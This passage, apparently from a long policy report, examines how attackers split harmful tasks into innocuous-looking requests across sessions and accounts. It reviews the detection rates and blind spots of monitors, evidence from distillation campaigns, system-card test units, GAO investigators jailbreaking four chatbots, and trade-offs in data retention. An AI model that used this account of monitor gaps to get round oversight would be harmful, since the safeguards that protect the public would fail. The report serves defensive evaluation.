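| Qwen3 14B | 58.5% | 3.5% |

These rates are per question. With a false-positive rate of 9 percent, someone who asked six questions for a harmless project would have about a 43 percent chance of being flagged at least once, if errors were independent. Recall here also differs from TwinGate's, which counts a whole goal as caught if the monitor blocks any part of it.

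The researchers also gave the judge five other questions that they knew came from the same goal. Recall with Llama 3.1 8B rose only from 76.5 to 77.5 percent, while the false-positive rate, calculated from the published precision and recall, fell from 9 to about 5 percent. Knowing exactly which questions belonged together would therefore have reduced false alarms, but the judge would still have missed almost a quarter of the harmful questions.

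A further test found that similar questions reduced the search model's accuracy far more than a large amount of unrelated traffic did. Among 50,000 real user messages, the question the model ranked first came from the right goal 95.7 percent of the time. Adding the parts of 24 other goals reduced this to 91.0 percent, but adding just five look-alike questions from other goals for each search reduced it to 77.2 percent.

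Those look-alikes are this study's closest equivalent to matched harmless requests. The researchers did not run the judge in these conditions, so its false-positive rate among look-alikes is unknown. They also did not check that the look-alikes asked for the same functionality. Like TwinGate, the method does not use account information, but its test does not meet the theorem's assumption about harmless users who want the same parts.

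In the three-account example, the judge might read the third stranger's request for C alongside the other strangers' requests for A and B and wrongly conclude that all three belong to one harmful plan. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* warns of this error and presents the method as a way to choose cases for review, not as a complete defence. The method also requires a searchable store of users' questions, which raises privacy concerns.

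### When grouping by content could work

The theorem's assumptions might fail, to the provider's advantage, if an attacker's requests show signs of their shared aim. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor designed to look for such signs. The monitor scores each request for suspicion and clusters similar requests from different accounts. When a cluster contains enough suspicious requests, or a new request looks suspicious by itself, a language model reads the most suspicious requests together and decides whether to block the new one.

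The monitor detected split attacks about 30 percent earlier than one that judged each conversation separately, and it caused almost no delay for about 99 percent of requests. Its advantage shrank as the researchers added more harmless traffic. That traffic came from ordinary coding and web tasks, so the test does not show how the monitor would treat people who need the same parts of a task as the attacker. An adapted version blocked nothing in the test by Sun and colleagues, but it was one of the four policies that read only the first 400 characters.

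The number of harmless requests matched to each of the attacker's requests made a large difference when Sun and colleagues varied it on the new kinds of task. With one harmless request for each of the attacker's, the running summary reduced task completion to 40 percent and the ledger written by a language model reduced it to 65 percent. With about 12, attackers completed at least 99 percent of tasks against every policy that stayed within the limits.

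Grouping by content may therefore work better for specialised knowledge that few people seek for harmless reasons than for common programming jobs. An evaluator should report how many matched requests a test contains for each part, and repeat the test with more and fewer of them.

### Evidence from outside the requests

Real attackers sometimes fail to keep their accounts from being linked. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude. Anthropic attributed the accounts to three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, which it accused of training their own models on Claude's answers to copy its abilities.

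Much of the evidence came from outside the text of the requests. Anthropic compared internet addresses, technical details attached to requests and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own services. The accounts Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek also shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times. In the three-account example, a shared payment card would help distinguish the two worlds, because three strangers would be unlikely to use the same one.

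These campaigns were probably easier to link than a split task would be. They averaged nearly 700 exchanges per account, while the tasks in the test by Sun and colleagues needed about four requests in total. Linkage can also group too many people together. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and served unrelated customers through them, so linking its accounts would not have shown which requests came from the same customer.

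Verified identity would make it harder for one person to open many accounts. After the campaigns, Anthropic tightened its checks for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which people had most often exploited to open fraudulent accounts. Even if a provider knew that the three accounts belonged to three different people, it could not rule out that they were working together. Sun and colleagues also suggest payment requirements, reputation and credentials that protect privacy. All of these make access harder for some harmless users.

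Authorised access would reduce a provider's need to know which users are working together. The provider could supply C only to people with a verified need for it, such as security testers with a contract, and only for systems they have permission to test. An attacker with any number of unverified accounts could then get A and B but not C. This could also help with the false claims of permission in the Cisco Talos logs, where the models had only the user's claim to rely on. However, harmless users who need C but have no credentials, such as students and hobbyists, would not be able to get it.

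A provider can also control how people use the outputs. If an agent has to run its code in the provider's sandbox, with restricted tools, the provider can inspect the combined result or prevent the code from reaching other systems. Such an inspection resembles the review of finished code in MOSAIC-Bench, which caught many flaws that the coding agents had missed. These controls work only while the parts stay in the provider's environment, so they cannot stop someone from copying three text answers and combining them elsewhere.

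## What developers and public bodies ask safety tests to cover

AI developers publish a system card with each major model, describing how they tested it and what they found. They also publish risk frameworks, which set out the dangers they prepare for. OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe misuse in terms of the harm a person causes with a model, but the safety scores that OpenAI and Anthropic publish are mostly for single responses and conversations.

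### OpenAI's threat model and its tests

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers OpenAI's first model to reach the level the company calls Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI says it assesses the risk of malicious hacking "at the operation and campaign level". It expects that a user may combine "individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts, products, and tools", which amounts to decomposition.

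The card's tests of the model's own behaviour use smaller units.

| Test | What the evaluator scores | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult conversations based on real use | The final response and any actions | Nothing that OpenAI's policies disallow |
| Fixed jailbreak prompts | The reply to each prompt | A refusal to give unsafe help |
| Jailbreaks that adapt over several turns | A series of attempts | No unsafe help in any attempt |
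| Sensitive requests to agents | The actions as well as the final response | No harmful action |
| Conversations about self-harm and violence | The response in light of the whole conversation | The model recognises implied intent and responds safely |

If the attacker in the adaptive jailbreak test gets 20 attempts, one unsafe answer is enough for the model to fail. But these are repeated attempts to get one harmful answer, not requests for different parts of a harmful task. A model that supplied A, B and C from the earlier example would pass, because no single answer gives unsafe help.

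OpenAI runs the jailbreak tests without the classifiers and other safeguards of the live service, so they measure only refusals. It also ran the conversations about self-harm and violence with a safeguard called safety context, which combines warning signs from a user's different conversations. That test uses evidence from more than one session, but only for those two subjects.

OpenAI already scores whole tasks when it measures what a model can do. ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, gives no credit for partial progress. Experts also had Astra try to break into a widely used browser without guidance. It succeeded after 29 hours against a version that lacked some protections, and after 12 more hours against the official release. These tests show how dangerous the model could be, but not whether the safeguards would stop someone who split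 the same work into separate requests.

In biology, OpenAI is less worried about a single answer getting past one layer of defence, because it expects that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps. It relies on refusals, blocks and bans to slow the attacker down, which works only if some of the steps look suspicious.

OpenAI has also trained Astra to refuse more when the service marks a user as potentially high risk, so its refusals can depend partly on the user's past even if the model cannot see the earlier conversations. A user whose earlier requests all looked harmless would not trigger the stricter setting unless another safeguard had linked those requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, again has a section on threat modelling.

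### Anthropic's and Google's documents

Anthropic reports safety test results for single requests and longer conversations separately. In September 2026, it wrote that Claude Mythos 5.1 handled "single-turn harmful requests" a little worse than its other recent models. Over several turns, Mythos 5.1 did about as well as its predecessor, Mythos 5. Averaging the two results would have hidden the difference. In July, Anthropic had reported the same two kinds of test for Claude Opus 5, along with how rarely the model refused harmless requests.

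A multi-turn test normally stays within one conversation, so a good result is weak evidence about tasks split across separate sessions. Anthropic's next card, reviewed by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, also has a section on malicious influence campaigns among its tests of agents. A campaign is a larger unit than a request, but an evaluator could still score each action in it separately.

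Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* describes misuse as "threat actors using critical capabilities of deployed or exfiltrated [stolen] models to cause harm". This definition covers both single requests and split tasks because it depends on the harm, not on how the person asked, but it does not specify which of the two an evaluator should test. Google DeepMind updated the framework to version 3.1 in April 2026.

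Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) applies an earlier version of the framework. It sorts severe risks by subject: weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, machine learning research and harmful manipulation. A developer could cover every subject on such a list and still test only requests that contain the whole task, so readers also need to know whether each score is based on a session, task or sequence.

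### OpenAI's move from judging intent to judging output

In 2025, OpenAI changed how it trains models to handle dangerous requests. Its older models learned to judge the user's intent from the request, then either comply fully or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives an example of this approach going wrong, in which OpenAI's o3 model gave full technical details in reply to one request but refused a more suspiciously worded request for the same information.

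Under the new method, the model learns to ask whether its answer would be safe. It can answer fully, give only general information that would not help someone cause harm, or decline and suggest something else. During training, one grading model scores the answer's safety and another its helpfulness, both from 0 to 1, and the model's reward is

reward = helpfulness × safety

Suppose a detailed but dangerous answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety. Its reward is the product, 0.09. A general answer that scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety gets 0.6, so training favours the general answer. OpenAI also changed its policy on illicit behaviour to match. Under the new policy, an answer is unsafe if it would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action". Intent still matters when someone openly states a harmful aim, in which case the model should refuse to give even general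 information.

Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in the safety method and tested them on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, with four answers to each prompt. The version trained with the new method was safer on requests that could serve good or bad ends, and about equally safe on plainly harmless and plainly malicious ones. Its safe answers to malicious requests were also more useful, by over a point on a four-point scale, because it offered alternatives where the older version only refused.

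This method should help against some of the behaviour in the Cisco Talos logs, where users claimed to have permission. If an answer would be dangerous no matter who received it, that claim should matter less. The method should also help when one part of a split task is itself dangerous, because the model may leave out the dangerous detail.

However, the safety score applies to a single answer. If A, B and C are each safe, each earns the full score of 1, even though together they accomplish T. The graders see the prompt as well as the answer, so they could consider earlier messages if the prompt included them. When the parts arrive in separate sessions, the grader would need a record of the other answers. Yuan and colleagues also graded each answer separately in their experiments, so their results do not show what several safe answers accomplish together.

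The new method might give slightly more help to someone who patiently misuses the model, because the model now answers some requests it would once have refused. This matters less if the general information is easy to find elsewhere.

Results for GPT-5, which OpenAI trained this way, are mixed. It still completed most of the split tasks in DecompBench, so judging outputs did not solve the problem. But in the biology test by Brown and colleagues, splitting questions worked less well on GPT-5 (45.3 percent) than on o3 (68.8 percent), which would fit with GPT-5's answers revealing less. The two models also differ in many other ways, so the training method may explain only part of the gap.

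### The US government's covert tests

In 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, used a larger unit when it tested whether undercover investigators could get usable attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) summarises the report, which became public in November. GAO's rule was to stop once a platform had produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without it. The unit was the whole attempt to get a plan, however many messages it took.

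All four chatbots refused the investigators' prepared requests. The investigators then improvised, using what GAO called common techniques for getting around safeguards. In less than 12 hours, they got information from each chatbot that GAO judged viable. They consulted a bomb squad commander and a specialist from an association of electric companies, and checked whether the suggested materials and places existed. They did not build or attack anything, and GAO could not verify every step.

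OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from the exercise and concluded that three fell short of its current policies. By that count, more than 99 percent of the responses were acceptable, yet the attempt as a whole succeeded. The three bad responses may have contained most of the important information, many acceptable responses may have added up to the plan, or GAO may have applied a stricter standard than OpenAI. In each case, the percentage of acceptable responses is a poor measure of whether the attempt succeeded.

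The platforms also acted against the investigators too late to prevent anything. One company suspended the undercover account, but only after the testing had ended. Two others deleted parts of the chat history the next day, and GAO couldn't tell whether that was a safeguard or an error. An evaluator who counted any suspension as a success would have credited the first company with a safeguard, even though the user already had the plan.

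GAO ran only four tests, one per platform and two for each scenario, and did not reveal which product belonged to which company. The companies have changed their products since the spring tests. Because GAO withheld its techniques, the results are not specific evidence about splitting up tasks. A viable plan also does not show how much the chatbots added to what the investigators could have found without them.

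### Binding duties and advice

GAO's findings do not bind developers, but the European Union's AI Act imposes legal duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose what it calls systemic risk. Article 55 requires these companies to evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. It does not specify whether a test should score a request, a conversation or a longer sequence. The duty to test applies to the model, while protection against split tasks depends largely on the service around it, which the wider duty to reduce risks could cover.

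Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they meet the AI Act's requirements. The code's safety chapter commits signatories to evaluations that match what realistic misusers could get out of a model. Since real attackers split up their work, a company that tested only whole requests would arguably fall short of that commitment.

Draft guidelines on managing misuse risk from NIST, the US standards agency, include watching for misuse after a model's release. The British AI Security Institute's principles for evaluating safeguards allow all safeguards to be tested together. A developer could follow both and choose to score whole tasks, but both are advice and create no legal duty to do so.

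### Who keeps the conversations

Monitoring across sessions requires a record of them, which many business customers' agreements prevent. Under zero data retention, OpenAI does not keep a customer's prompts or the model's responses after processing a request, except for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material. OpenAI acknowledges in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that its existing safety checks for these customers "evaluate each interaction individually". Such checks would miss a task whose parts all look acceptable.

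In August 2026, OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, a system that uses automated checks to look for patterns across related interactions. OpenAI's staff receive only the category and severity of any alert. The table compares this system with OpenAI's existing terms and with those that Anthropic introduced for its Fable 5 model in June.

| Arrangement | Who holds the conversations | What a monitor can compare |
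|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, zero retention with existing checks | Not OpenAI | Nothing beyond the current interaction |
| OpenAI, zero retention with Private Safety Processing | The customer | Related interactions |
| OpenAI storage with the customer's own encryption keys | OpenAI, but its staff cannot read them | Related interactions |
| Anthropic's original terms for Fable 5 | Anthropic, for 30 days | Up to 30 days of sessions |

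Anthropic has since moved closer to OpenAI's approach. In August, the press reported that it would let businesses with zero-retention policies keep the data on their own servers or with certain cloud providers. Until that option was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 without Anthropic keeping any data.

OpenAI and Anthropic agree on why history matters. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes OpenAI as seeing risks that do not show up in "one single prompt and response pair". The companies disagree on whether the provider must hold the records. OpenAI argues that compulsory retention conflicts with many organisations' security obligations and with their promises to the people they serve. The data it is concerned about includes financial records, health data and unpublished research. OpenAI also has a commercial reason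 to argue this, since it sells to those organisations.

In its developer documentation, OpenAI reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for zero retention. Customers who combine zero retention with Private Safety Processing must set up their own storage and meet further technical requirements, which may be harder for a small company than for a bank.

OpenAI's Private Safety Processing would make some investigations harder. Anthropic's staff spent ten days mapping the 2025 espionage campaign, but OpenAI's staff cannot read a flagged conversation unless the customer chooses to share it. This works well if a customer's employee is misusing the service and the employer wants to help, but badly if the customer is the attacker. OpenAI would also find it harder to recognise its own false alarms, which could make up most of the alerts if misuse is rare.

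OpenAI gives no detection or false-alarm rates in its August post and does not explain how the system identifies related interactions. The post mentions attackers who coordinate across accounts, but if each customer holds its own data, it may still be hard to link the interactions of someone who works through two customers.

A provider could keep only the sessions its safeguards flag. Anthropic's zero-retention terms allow the company to do this for up to two years, according to PhyseaWiki, an online reference that quotes the terms. This helps with users who make openly harmful requests, but a session that supplied a harmless-looking part of a split task would probably not be flagged, so the provider would no longer have it when the next part arrived.

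How long a provider keeps records also matters. Thirty days of records would cover the three requests in the task T example, which arrive within about two weeks, but only part of an operation like Hephaestus, which ran for months. A provider could keep a summary for longer, such as Magnet's list of the capabilities each user has obtained. This would reveal less than full conversations but would still record what a particular person had been doing.

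Other parties may seek the records a company keeps. In *The New York Times*' lawsuit against OpenAI, the plaintiffs asked a court to make the company keep all user content indefinitely. OpenAI fought the demand as an overreach that put users' privacy at risk. Business customers with zero-retention agreements for OpenAI's API were exempt. The dispute shows that a provider does not fully control what happens to stored conversations, although it did not concern safety monitoring.

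### The cost to legitimate researchers

Much of the disruption from stricter safeguards falls on people whose honest work resembles misuse. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, estimated that Fable 5's safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and AI research intervened in roughly 5 percent of ordinary queries, which the weaker Opus model then answered. At that rate, someone who sent 200 queries a day would get the weaker model about ten times. Researchers in those fields would probably get it more often.

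Mowshowitz nevertheless defended the terms, including the 30 days of retention. He argued that Anthropic would not have released the model to everyone without safeguards, so the realistic alternative was to use Opus for everything. He wanted the company to reduce the rate to 1 percent and then to 0.1 percent, which would mean one interruption every five days for the same user. His argument is persuasive for people who can choose Opus instead, but less persuasive for an organisation that needs the strongest model and is not allowed to let an outside company keep its data.

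Developers can also relax a safeguard where it mostly hinders defenders. Anthropic lets all users of Opus 5 look for vulnerabilities in source code, but blocks them from doing so in compiled programs, which attackers more often need to do. Many programmers therefore don't have to prove who they are, though the block still affects defenders who have to examine software without its source code.

For more sensitive work, Anthropic checks who the user is. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. An approved laboratory no longer has to show in each session that its questions are innocent.

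Users still need monitoring after they are approved. OpenAI, which has its own programme for trusted cybersecurity users, lists stolen accounts and work outside the approved purpose among the risks it plans for. An attacker who takes over a trusted account would face fewer refusals than an ordinary user, so a test of such a programme should cover both the approval checks and the monitoring of approved users.
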